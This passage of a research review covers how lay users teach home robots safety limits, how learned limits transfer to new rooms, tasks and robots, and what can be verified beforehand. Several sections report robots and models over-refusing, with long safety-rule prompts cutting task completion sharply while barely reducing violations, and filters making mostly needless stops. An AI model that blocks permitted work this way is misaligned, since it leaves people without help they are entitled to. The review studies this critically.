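The researchers tested the system in 130 simulated homes. It satisfied all its constraints 96% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 66% of the time when bathing someone in bed. Even with perfect information about the scene, it reached only 74% for bed bathing, so better cameras would solve only part of the problem.

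They then tested feeding and food preparation with real robot arms and five participants per scenario, aged 20 to 26. At a shared meal, participants rated the robot with the generated constraints significantly higher for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction than the version without them. In the cooking scenario, the robot turned its knife away as people approached. Participants rated it well, but the researchers did not run the unconstrained version with a knife for safety reasons, so these ratings cannot be compared with a baseline.

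A test with five people is enough to show that the system runs outside simulation and that some users notice and like the difference, but it is far too small to measure risk. Even if the robot frightened 45% of users, there would be a 5% chance that none of the five were frightened. Results from young adults also can't show how the robot would suit someone frail or unable to move away.

### Users who cannot push, speak or react quickly

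Some of the people who most need help with washing or eating cannot speak, as PrioriTouch requires, or move a hand quickly enough to press a stop button. For them, a robot that waits for a signal to continue is safer than one that relies on a signal to stop. In Silver and colleagues' feeding system, users can start the next bite by pressing a button or opening their mouth, or they can let the robot continue automatically. With the first two options, a user who does nothing gets no bite. The automatic option is a poor choice for someone who cannot object in time, because the robot continues unless the user objects. Slower motion also helps, because the robot covers less distance while the user is responding.

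Users can also teach the robot before it moves. Someone who can make one reliable movement, such as blinking or pressing a switch, can answer yes-or-no questions at their own pace. The pictures in Silver and colleagues' online study let users judge a blocked view without a robot arm in front of their face. Force is harder to judge from a picture, so the robot would have to start with a very light touch and ask before each increase.

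Involuntary movement makes body signals less reliable. The study of clinicians bathing patients found that patients moved a lot, both voluntarily and in response to the washing. A robot could mistake a tremor for a refusal, or a spasm for a request for more force. Mistaking a tremor for a refusal only interrupts the wash, so the robot should pause or ease off when a movement is unclear.

A carer can answer some questions on the person's behalf, such as which shoulder is sore, but cannot feel how hard the robot is pressing. There is little direct evidence from people who rely on carers. The eight people in PrioriTouch's bathing test had no visible mobility limitations. The researchers asked them to keep still, but they could all say when something hurt.

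## How well lay people teach, and how the kinds of feedback compare

A robot can learn a limit from feedback only if the person keeps giving accurate answers for as long as the software needs them. Many tests use a simulated teacher that never tires or forgets, so they miss problems that appear in studies with real people.

### Teachers get tired

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of collecting preferences from ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

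A multiple-choice questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely by speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method required 153 pairwise comparisons, but the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants had completed about 41 comparisons by then. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants rated free comments as less work than comparisons on every measure. However, the test put comparisons at a disadvantage because participants were asked to judge every possible pair, and software that picks informative pairs needs far fewer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even this smaller number is too many for people with severe impairments, but they did not test this. They also couldn't compare the resulting robot behaviour, because fatigue had left the comparison data incomplete. Three occupational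 therapists judged that the rules a language model derived from the comments matched what users had asked for.

Easier feedback can be less precise. When Madan and colleagues let people describe uncomfortable pressure instead of setting its magnitude, mental workload fell significantly, but the robot then had to estimate the change in newtons from phrases like "a bit less".

### Rules that people leave out

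People rarely state rules that others would take for granted. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) gives the example of asking someone to fetch an object "without waking the baby". A person would know to walk softly and close doors quietly, but a robot would need to be told those limits. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) treats the single word "carefully" as a complete instruction, and the planner must work out the limits from it.

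People notice a missing rule more easily once they see the consequences. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018), users taught a Baxter robot to move objects, but its model of the task lacked the condition that the target zone must be empty. All the users noticed the omission when they saw the robot fail. Most then struggled to state the condition as "zone A is empty" and suggested a prohibition instead, such as "Do not place the object on zone A, if it is occupied". Software could accept either wording. The greater problem for a home is that users found the missing rule by watching the robot fail, which is harmless when it is moving a wooden block but could burn someone when it is carrying hot tea.

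Demonstrations have gaps too. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy with the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations.

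Suppose the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees in four demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop is 10, 45, 25 and 60 cm. The tilt hardly varies, so the person was probably controlling it. To judge whether the variation in distance is unusual, the software simulates teachers who care about the distance and teachers who ignore it. If the observed spread is four times as likely for teachers who ignore it, and both kinds of teacher were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the person ignored the distance to the laptop. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about this distance and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than without guidance. The check would miss a neglected feature that happened to stay constant.

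*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, uses comparisons instead of further demonstrations. Its method keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they implied about neglected ones, and tells the user which feature to look at. Twelve participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Choosing questions this way and explaining them each improved what the robot learned, and the explanations also reduced workload. However, the researchers told participants about all four goals, including staying away from the laptop, so the study did not test whether people would have thought of these goals themselves.

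The comparisons took place on a screen because a real arm with a safety filter would show users only acceptable motions, so they could never reject a bad one.

### Inconsistent and badly timed answers

Some inconsistent answers are mistakes, but others look inconsistent only because the robot's scoring method is too simple. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it could startle them. If speed and silence each earn 1 point, the fast, silent robot gets 2, the highest possible score. No positive weights for the two features can put it last, so the software would treat a sensible answer as an error. Adding a separate feature for the combination would solve this, but a designer would have to think of it.

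*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback the system requested with feedback people volunteered. Requests produced more responses (9.22 on average, against 5.24) with no measurable increase in mental effort, but volunteered feedback was a far better indicator of how safe people felt. Requested feedback was also more positive on average, perhaps because people tend to approve when a robot asks and nothing is obviously wrong. A home robot should therefore accept objections at any time, and should not treat a requested "yes" as strong evidence that someone feels safe.

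Volunteering an objection can be very easy. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gave 133 users, including children, a single button to tell a serving robot to reconsider. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks (86%), eight of them only because of the button. Without those eight, its success rate would have been 70%. The study shows that people of all ages can use such a button, but because the tasks were taking orders and serving, it does not show that they would press it in time to prevent an injury.

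### What teachers think the robot has learned

People use a robot's behavior to judge what it has learned, which can mislead them. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined this problem by reviewing 20 published studies. For each study, they compared when the robot's software updated with when the teacher would have believed it had.

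In some studies, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its scripted gaze and responses made it look as if it did. Teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for it. In other studies, the software learned only after the last demonstration, so teachers couldn't see what the robot already knew and gave it redundant examples. In one study, just having the robot change position between demonstrations made people consider variety more important.

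Dallas and colleagues drew the 20 studies from a single reference list, so their analysis identifies patterns but not how common they are. For safety, the most worrying pattern is the false impression that the robot has learned. An owner who pushes the arm away from the vase and sees the robot respond may assume that it now has a rule, and leave the room. The robot could prevent this by stating the rule it has stored, or by saying that it has stored none.

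### Approval, corrections and demonstrations side by side

Few studies test several kinds of feedback on the same task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) does, using a simulated robot that could dirty a rug while pushing a box and a simulated car that could splash pedestrians. Severe side effects carried a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5.

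| Feedback | What it costs the user | Side effects that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or rejecting random actions | Judging single actions out of context | Far fewer after 500 answers, but mild ones persisted if the user objected only to severe ones |
| Corrections | Watching the robot constantly | Fell with the least feedback |
| Demonstrations | Performing the whole task, with no need to supervise | Fewer than with no feedback, but some persisted however many demonstrations the robot received |

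The last row applies to side effects the robot could avoid. When some damage was unavoidable, demonstrations did about as well as the other methods, while strict approval did worse because it treated mild and severe damage alike.

The software in this study makes strong assumptions. After a correction, it marks every other action in that state as unacceptable. If a robot is about to drive onto the rug and the owner tells it to go left, the software also rules out going right, even if that would protect the rug just as well. With demonstrations, it marks the robot's planned action as harmful wherever the person did something different.

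A program that knew the true penalties gave all the answers, so the ranking shows how informative each kind of feedback is when nobody makes mistakes. The study also excluded catastrophic side effects and put the robot's task ahead of avoiding damage. Putting the task first may be acceptable when the robot risks dirtying a rug, but not when it risks scalding someone.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose changing the environment instead of teaching the robot. Rolling up the rug or putting the vase on a shelf takes a minute and can remove a risk the robot could not avoid by any route.

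### Letting the robot choose what to ask for

Since no format is best throughout, a robot could choose one for each question. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, score each format roughly like this:

usefulness = chance of an answer / (effort × remaining mismatch) + bonus for rarely used formats

The remaining mismatch is how far the robot's predictions differ from the user's feedback after it has learned from that format. Suppose approval has a 90% chance of an answer, an effort of 1 and a mismatch of 0.5, for a score of 1.8. A correction has a 60% chance of an answer, an effort of 3 and a mismatch of 0.1, for a score of 2. If the bonuses are equal, the robot asks for a correction. If the user finds corrections harder and the effort of a correction rises to 4, its score falls to 1.5 and the robot asks for approval instead.

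In four simulated tests, this method caused about as little damage as the best alternative, or less. Avoiding damage made trips longer. In a room with vases, trips averaged 36 units for a robot that ignored the vases, 54 for one that knew every penalty in advance, and 63 for the one that learned the penalties.

Corrections alone worked well with little feedback. Ranking two actions worked less well, partly because the software marks the rejected action as unacceptable even when both are safe. Ranking worked better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations helped most before corrections in one test and after them in another.

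Anand and Saisubramanian assume that users answer immediately and accurately, and that their chance of answering in each format stays the same. The experience of Shankar and colleagues' participants suggests otherwise, because a question that is easy at the start can be exhausting half an hour later.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines the three kinds of feedback in one learner. The software makes small changes to each motion the person demonstrated or corrected, then trains a neural network to score the person's version above the altered ones. Preferences train the same network, so the designers don't have to list features in advance.

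In simulation, combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences worked better than using any one or two of them. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks, and each person gave two of each kind of feedback. On the task of reaching a goal while staying away from the user, the learned motion was significantly closer to the ideal than with any of three rival methods, which also received six inputs. Teaching and learning took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for two of the rivals. Participants did not find it significantly easier to give feedback this way.

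The competing methods used different learning software as well as different feedback, so the user study can't show how much mixing kinds of feedback helped. The study also measured how close each motion was to the ideal, but not how often the arm came too close to the person.

When the robot picks its own questions, the order in which it collects feedback can matter. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under their model of human choices, collecting demonstrations before asking preference questions gives at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration outlines the whole task, and the robot can then ask about what is still unclear. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users rated a robot trained with both demonstrations and preference questions as better at its task than one trained on demonstrations alone, but there was no evidence that they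 found the training easier.

Comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their question study with those of a separate group who had given extra demonstrations by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

### Teaching through a go-between

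A user can also teach through a person or program that turns their wishes into robot commands. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) compared two such mediators in a packing task with 12 participants. One was an expert with more than 200 hours of experience operating robots remotely. The other was a voice agent that matched spoken keywords to fixed commands without a large language model.

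The task closest to a safety constraint was to place a soft object so that it protected a fragile one from a heavy one. The score depended on how far the soft object was from the line between the other two:

score = e^(−distance from the line / half the object's width)

An object exactly on the line scored 1, and one off by half its width scored 0.37. The researchers counted the two mediators as equivalent if the evidence indicated that their average scores differed by no more than 0.10.

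They found equivalence for packing objects tightly or loosely and for grouping related objects, but could not establish it for protection. This gives no grounds for replacing the expert with the voice agent for protection, though it doesn't prove that the agent was worse. Participants were still significantly more satisfied with what the robot had learned about protection through the voice agent, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring the result.

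People used fewer words with the voice agent than with the expert, partly because they had a card of accepted phrases and gave the agent only one instruction, but could talk to the expert continuously. Eight of the 12 found the two equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three chose the voice agent and four saw no difference. Kotapati and colleagues suggest leaving ambiguous or high-stakes requests to human experts.

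### Care providers teaching in a home

Most of these studies took place in a single session, often with students. Moorman and colleagues plan to follow people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, as they teach a pair of robot arms in a real home environment at Georgia Tech. Their 2026 paper describes only the study design, with no results yet.

One group will make three visits. On the first, they will watch videos of an expert and practise breaking tasks into teachable skills. On the second, they will teach new tasks with automated feedback, including a replay of what the robot has learned and a preview in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. A second group will skip the first visit, which will show whether the initial training helps.

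The study is about skills rather than safety constraints, but one of its planned measures would be useful for both. It is the gap between how well participants think the robot performs and how well it does. If a carer rates the robot at 90% and it achieves 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of the gap, but for safety an overestimate is much worse than an underestimate, because the carer may stop watching the robot.

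### The seven kinds of feedback compared

| Feedback | What one response tells the robot | Effort | Must harm come close first? | Typical error | Can the user inspect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Which motion is better, but not whether either is acceptable | Low per answer, tiring in large numbers | No, if shown on a screen | Learning a trade-off instead of a limit; missing rare hazards | Hardly; weights mean little to most users |
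| Correction | Which change would improve the current motion | Constant watching, sometimes physical effort | Usually | A wrong or late push; a boundary learned on one side only | Partly, by watching later motions |
| Stop signal | This state is unsafe or soon will be | One press, but constant watching | Usually | Stopping too early, too late or not at all | Hardly, unless the robot shows the boundary |
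| Demonstration | One acceptable way to do the task | High, especially when guiding an arm | No | Forbidding places the user simply didn't visit | Only if the software displays the forbidden areas |
| Spoken rule | An object or action to limit, sometimes with a condition | Low for people who can speak or type | No | Leaving out details; choosing the wrong object | Yes, if the robot shows its reading and the marked area |
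| Drawn zone | Which part of the floor is off limits | Low with a tablet | No | A misplaced border or the wrong side closed off | Yes, on a map |
| Temporal logic | What must hold always, eventually or in a certain order | High to write, lower when answering examples | No | Omitting "always"; misreading "until" | In principle, but people often misread formulas |

Spoken rules and drawn zones are the best starting point for limits that an owner can name, because the owner can give them before any danger arises and check the result. Corrections and stop signals are more useful for limits that nobody thought to mention. Demonstrations and comparisons suit preferences about how to do a task within those limits.

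### When members of a household disagree

A home often has several teachers, and they may want different things. If one person prefers a detour round the rug and another prefers the shortcut across it, their answers would cancel out in the earlier rug calculation. The software's estimate would be as uncertain as before, even though both people answered clearly. The software therefore needs to record who gave each answer.

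Averaging feedback from different users can also violate a limit that one of them set. If one parent wants the robot to stay at least 1 m from the crib and the other is happy with 0.4 m, the average is 0.7 m, which is too close for the first parent. For a safety constraint, the robot should keep the larger distance until the parents agree.

There is very little evidence about how households would settle such disputes. Shah and colleagues' software separated the tastes of two demonstrators, but both were simulated and had the same constraint. *LUDIUS* tests whether a robot treats residents and delivery people differently, and requires it to ask before changing a device setting or touching anything private. Neither shows what should happen when two residents with equal authority disagree.

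A reasonable policy would let anyone at risk stop the robot or add a temporary limit, but let only the person whom a limit protects, or someone entitled to act for them, relax or delete it. A guest could ask the robot to keep its distance, but couldn't reduce the distance that a resident had chosen. If a limit protects an object, such as a vase or a rug, the authority to relax or delete it would belong to the object's owner. Passing on a request should not give a carer or voice agent the authority to change the limit.

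Adding limits can cause harm too. A relative who bans the robot from a bedroom may cut off someone who relies on it for water or medicine. The robot should therefore tell people about any new limit that affects them, say who set it, and let them challenge it.

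## Whether learned constraints hold in new rooms, tasks and robots

Even if a household agrees on a limit and teaches it well, the robot may break it later when the room, an object, the task, the robot's body or the user changes. For example, a rule about a vase might have to hold with new furniture, a second vase, a request to water the plant beside the first, a replacement robot, and a carer who has never used the robot before.

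The evidence for the five is uneven. There is a proof about robot bodies. The evidence on rooms, objects and tasks comes from benchmarks, mostly in simulation and with rules that researchers wrote. The evidence on new users is only indirect and comes from studies of other questions.

### What a safe demonstration cannot show

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a constraint inferred from demonstrations depends on the robot that the demonstrator was driving. Nothing a robot does in the unsafe set is sure to prevent failure, so a demonstrator who always avoids failure must also stay out of that set. (This assumes that the demonstrator never relies on luck, such as a dry floor on a fast turn.)

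A person who tries only to keep the robot from touching the vase has the same best routes as one who tries to avoid every state that could lead to touching it. Their demonstrations look identical, so no software can determine from them which rule the person had in mind.

The software ends up with the larger set because of how it compares behaviour. It first trains a robot without any constraint, and some randomness in the training makes that robot visit every state now and then. It then gives each state a cost:

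learned cost = ln(robot's visit rate / demonstrator's visit rate)

If the robot spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator spends 4%, the cost is ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.69. If the demonstrator never enters that state, the denominator is zero and the cost is infinite. The demonstrator never enters the unsafe set, so the software forbids all of it, including states where the robot has not yet touched anything.

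The proof also requires the demonstrator to visit every safe state at least occasionally. Nobody does that while demonstrating a single task, so constraints learned from single-task demonstrations also forbid safe areas of the floor.

Qadri and colleagues checked the result with the game between two programs that Kim and colleagues designed. A trained program drove a simulated car around a circular obstacle between about 200 pairs of start and goal points. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. The researchers calculated each car's true unsafe set on a grid of eight million points. The clumsy car had the larger unsafe set, and the constraint learned from its trips resembled that set rather than the obstacle. The agile car's unsafe set was nearly the same as the obstacle, which is why earlier experiments with agile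 robots made it look as if the software had found the failure set, meaning the obstacle itself. The learned constraints didn't match the unsafe sets exactly, partly because 200 trips left some of the space unvisited.

### Moving a rule to a faster robot, or a slower one

Suppose two robots drive at a fixed speed and can avoid things only by turning, at up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second. A robot heading straight at the long edge of a rug needs this much floor to turn alongside it:

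turning radius = speed / turning rate

The owner's rule for both robots is to stay off the rug. The slow robot drives at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.5 m to avoid it, while the fast one drives at 1 m/s and needs 1 m. So from the slow robot's demonstrations, the software learns not to head straight at the rug from less than 0.5 m away, but from the fast robot's it learns a limit of 1 m.

| Rule learned on | Rule copied to | Starts turning at | Needs | Result |
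|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robot | Fast robot | 0.5 m | 1 m | Drives half a metre onto the rug |
| Fast robot | Slow robot | 1 m | 0.5 m | Loses half a metre of usable floor |

The copied rule would keep the slow robot from coming through a doorway that faces the rug from 0.8 m away, even though the robot could drive out and turn in time to avoid the rug.

A filter can prevent the dangerous error by treating the learned boundary as if it were the edge of the rug, then calculating how the new robot can avoid crossing it. The fast robot would then correctly start turning at 1 m. The slow robot would still be too cautious, because the rule it received includes the extra half metre.

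Qadri and colleagues analyse such transfers in theory but don't test them by moving a constraint between their two cars. They conclude that a constraint learned from a very agile robot suits any other robot, while one learned from a clumsy robot makes an agile robot over-cautious. They also say that a moderately agile robot's constraint makes a clumsier one over-cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. Any route that keeps the clumsier robot safe already avoids every state in which the more agile one couldn't stay safe, so the transferred constraint doesn't rule out any additional safe routes.

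The problem can arise even with the same robot. When an owner demonstrates with an empty cup, the robot can move more sharply than it can later, when it has to brake gently with a full cup.

When the robot stays the same, a filter can use the learned set directly, so nobody has to specify the failure set or run the reachability calculation. The learned set can also shorten training, because the robot doesn't spend time on behaviour that is bound to fail.

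For other cases, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots and keeping only the states that are forbidden under every constraint. For the two robots above, this would leave a 0.5 m margin around the rug, and adding a robot that can stop almost instantly would shrink the region to roughly the rug itself. A manufacturer with several robot models could try this more easily than a household with one robot. Spoken rules and drawn zones mostly avoid the problem because they describe the rug, and the filter then calculates the margin for the robot it runs on. Distances from people are an exception because a different robot body can change the distance the user wants, as Gao and colleagues found when their robot stretched out its arms.

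### New rooms

A rule about a particular rug is of little use in a different room. Ravichandran and colleagues' system, CORE, writes new rules from what its camera shows. They tested it in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half the runs, the planned route would have taken the robot somewhere it should not go, such as past a line of traffic cones, while in the rest the route was harmless, though sometimes narrow.

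| Filter | Harmless routes completed | Unsafe routes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct rules, supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Rules a language model wrote before seeing the place | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

General rules transferred badly. They worked for obvious cases such as hazard signs but missed most others. An owner who knows the room should be able to write better rules than the language model did, and the second row suggests that good rules from an owner would work about as well as CORE's.

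CORE correctly handled 13 of 15 harmless routes and 13 of 15 unsafe ones on a real four-legged robot in a laboratory with desks, people and hazard signs. None of the four failures came from the filter, but 30 runs in one laboratory aren't enough to estimate how often the robot would misread a home.

Timing is another weakness. The method assumes the robot recognises a forbidden area before entering it, but the model Ravichandran and colleagues chose took 4.1 seconds to interpret an image. A robot moving at 1 m/s would cover about 4 m in that time. In some of the simulated failures, the model produced the right rule too late.

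### New objects and unfamiliar hazards

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure whether general AI models recognise physical danger in new scenes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, whose scenes are based on real images and hospital injury reports, and used models to write safety rules from such examples. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and also tests robot-specific limits.

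The models did best on written descriptions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 correctly picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best model was right 74% of the time about how a proposed action would change the risk. Accuracy on video was 27 percentage points lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 75 cm.

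The test closest to a user's rule gave the model a limit and a picture. For example, the robot could lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the model had to point to the items the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The wording was clear, so the models must have struggled to judge weight or shape from an image and relate it to the robot's body. Jindal and colleagues designed the pictures to be hard and kept only those that contained a forbidden object, so models would probably break the limit less often in an ordinary kitchen. Models did better when they had longer to reason, but a moving robot often doesn't have that time.

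Those scores date from September 2025. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer robotics model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a successor benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure.

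Google doesn't treat these gains as a guarantee. In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would seem to include carrying hot tea past a vase. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

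### New tasks

A new task can take the robot into areas where nobody has corrected it. For example, participants taught the drone's boundary only along the top edge of the gate. The task may also require actions in an order that nobody considered.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose robot policies on 50 simulated kitchen tasks and 40 simpler tabletop ones, though not every policy did both. It expressed safety rules in temporal logic and tracked them with automata, much as Safety Chip does, but its automata monitored the robot's actual motion and recorded violations without blocking them. One rule required the robot to keep a stable grip on an object until releasing it. Another barred the robot from touching a clean bowl after raw food without a sanitising step in between.

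Each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs in the kitchens and in 3% to 27% of its runs on the tabletop tasks. Some of these runs still counted as successes because the task ended as it should. For plating and serving food, successful runs had about 10 violations per 100 opportunities to break a rule, compared with 6 across all runs. Longer tasks had about 7.5 violations per 100 opportunities, compared with 3 for single-step tasks.

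Policies that were better at chores were not reliably safer. They were safer on the tabletop tasks but tended to be less safe in the kitchens, although the kitchen trend was not statistically significant with only five policies.

The benchmark also shows how a rule might extend to new objects. Its rules refer to properties such as "fragile" or "raw", and a catalogue assigns 60 such properties to 262 kinds of object and fixture. Every rule about fragile things would apply to a new vase, provided the robot knew the vase was fragile. The software looked up these properties and read exact positions and contacts from the simulator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a home robot would have to judge all of this with its own sensors.

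### New users

Some limits should still apply when the user changes, since the vase is just as breakable when a new carer gives the instructions. A comfortable distance, however, varies from person to person. With someone new, a robot could start at a distance that suits most people, such as the 66 cm estimated from Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, and then adjust.

Yang and colleagues' coffee test found no significant difference between personal and pooled boundaries, but with only 12 people, it could easily have missed a real one. A boundary pooled from several people also differs from one inherited from the previous resident.

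### Wrong context, forgotten history and no safe way to stop

Several of these changes can happen at once in a real home. In their October 2026 position paper from Berkeley, Tsai and colleagues argue for "open-world safety", meaning that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't complete the task. They describe three ways a robot might fail to do so and illustrate each with a thought experiment that no robot has carried out.

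The robot may misread the context, as with the lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. Tsai and colleagues propose testing for this with pairs of trials that have the same request and the same positions and differ only in whether the cord is caught. If the robot behaves the same way in both trials, it has not taken the caught cord into account.

It may also forget the history, as with the half-rinsed paint cloth. They suggest storing each restriction with the object it concerns and the evidence needed to lift it, so that the cloth stays off limits until the robot has checked that same cloth. Such evidence is hard to get. Hansen and Xu report that in 57.4% of cases, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly judges which fifth of a task a robot has reached. This is better than competing models, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a cloth is clean.

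A change in load may also leave the robot with no safe way to stop. Suppose it makes the same delivery with an empty container and then with one full of water, and someone steps in front of it each time. Its usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person from the full one. A gentler stop would avoid both hitting and splashing the person only if it began earlier, so the robot has to recognize that its load has changed how it can stop safely.

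These failures can combine. The robot might notice the caught cord, leave the lamp alone, do another task, and forget the cord by the time it returns. Each component could work as designed while relying on the same outdated information about the room. This is a persuasive argument for what tests should cover, but thought experiments can't show how common such failures are.

### Too narrow to protect, too broad to live with

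The robot can cause harm if a constraint is too narrow, and it can't work if the constraint is too broad, perhaps because a vague phrase closed off most of a room.

In daily use, the owner would see many more needless stops than missed hazards, because most trips are harmless. Suppose a home robot's filter makes mistakes as often as CORE did on the real robot, on 2 of every 15 dangerous routes and 2 of every 15 harmless ones. If 10 of the robot's next 1,000 trips are dangerous, the filter will block about 9 of them. It will also block about 132 of the 990 harmless trips, so roughly 94% of its stops will be needless. If the owner gets annoyed and switches the filter off, it will no longer protect against any of the dangerous trips.

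More caution doesn't always buy more safety, either. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of one robot policy:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Task and a short safety paragraph | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Task and a long list of safety rules | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long list reduced the robot's successes by 84% but its violations by only 9%, which shows that a robot can complete few tasks and still be unsafe. This policy was trained differently from those in the main comparison and worked in different kitchens, so its high starting violation rate doesn't show how a new room affects safety.

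Blocking an action can also leave a hazard in place. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises safeguards such as Safety Chip for halting the task, because some household risks develop during an innocent request and require the robot to act. For example, if a pan starts to overheat while a robot is fetching a plate, stopping the robot doesn't stop the pan from overheating. Tsai and colleagues therefore distinguish a needless refusal from safe non-completion, in which the robot gives up delivering a hot drink but first puts it down away from people.

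An overly broad limit is also easier for an owner to fix than an overly narrow one, because the owner will notice a blocked doorway at once but may not discover a gap in the protection around the vase until the vase breaks. It therefore seems sensible to start with a broad limit where the harm would be serious, and to have the robot tell the owner which rule is blocking it, so that the owner can relax that rule without switching off the others.

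### Tests in real homes

Figure tested real robots with new rooms and objects in 30 rented homes, but measured how well they did chores, not whether they respected limits set by residents. Other studies let people set their own limits, but not in their own homes. Wilde and colleagues' participants drew rules for a simulated industrial site, and Yang and colleagues' participants taught a robot arm their boundaries for one coffee-serving task. Feng and colleagues tested a single rule, which they had chosen themselves, on a real robot in an office. Moorman and colleagues plan a study in a home environment, but it is about skills rather than limits.

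Robot vacuums are the closest everyday example of lay users setting constraints for a robot, since owners draw zones in their own homes. But that experience provides little evidence about whether a rule for handling hot tea would still hold after the owner adds a new armchair to the room.

None of these studies tested whether a resident's own safety rule still held after the furniture, task or robot changed. Tsai and colleagues call for a physical test arena and an annual competition in which robots would do realistic household tasks under hazards that had already proved difficult in simulation. The organisers could ask residents for their own safety rules beforehand, then move a vase, change the chore or swap the robot, one at a time, and count how often the robot broke a rule and how often it stopped needlessly.

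## What can be verified before the robot is used

Until researchers have tested residents' own rules in changing homes, owners and manufacturers must rely largely on checks they can make in advance. These are verification, which tests whether the robot obeys the stated constraint, and validation, which tests whether that constraint is what the user meant.

A robot can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Suppose an owner tells the robot to stay off the rug, and the robot marks a patch of bare floor next to it. If the robot never enters that patch, it passes verification, but it fails validation because it still drives over the rug. A robot that marks the rug correctly but has brakes too worn to stop at the edge passes validation and fails verification. Much of verification can be done mathematically, but validation needs the user, because nobody else knows what they meant.

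### What a reachability proof covers

A filter based on reachability analysis, such as the one Santos and colleagues used, can come with a proof of this form:

if the robot starts outside the unsafe set, moves as the model predicts, knows its own state and sends every command through the filter, then it never enters the stored failure set

The conclusion holds for every possible trajectory, including those nobody has tried, and testing cannot establish that. The engineers still have to make sure that the conditions after "if" are true.

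Some of the proof's assumptions are fairly easy to meet. Engineers can measure braking on carpet, wood and wet tiles, then use the worst result plus a safety margin. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 5 cm, they can enlarge the failure set by 5 cm in every direction and the proof still holds. But no margin helps if the camera misses a vase entirely, because the proof is then correct only for a room without the vase. A robot that passes the vase 20 times a day and overlooks it once in 1,000 passes makes about seven unprotected passes a year.

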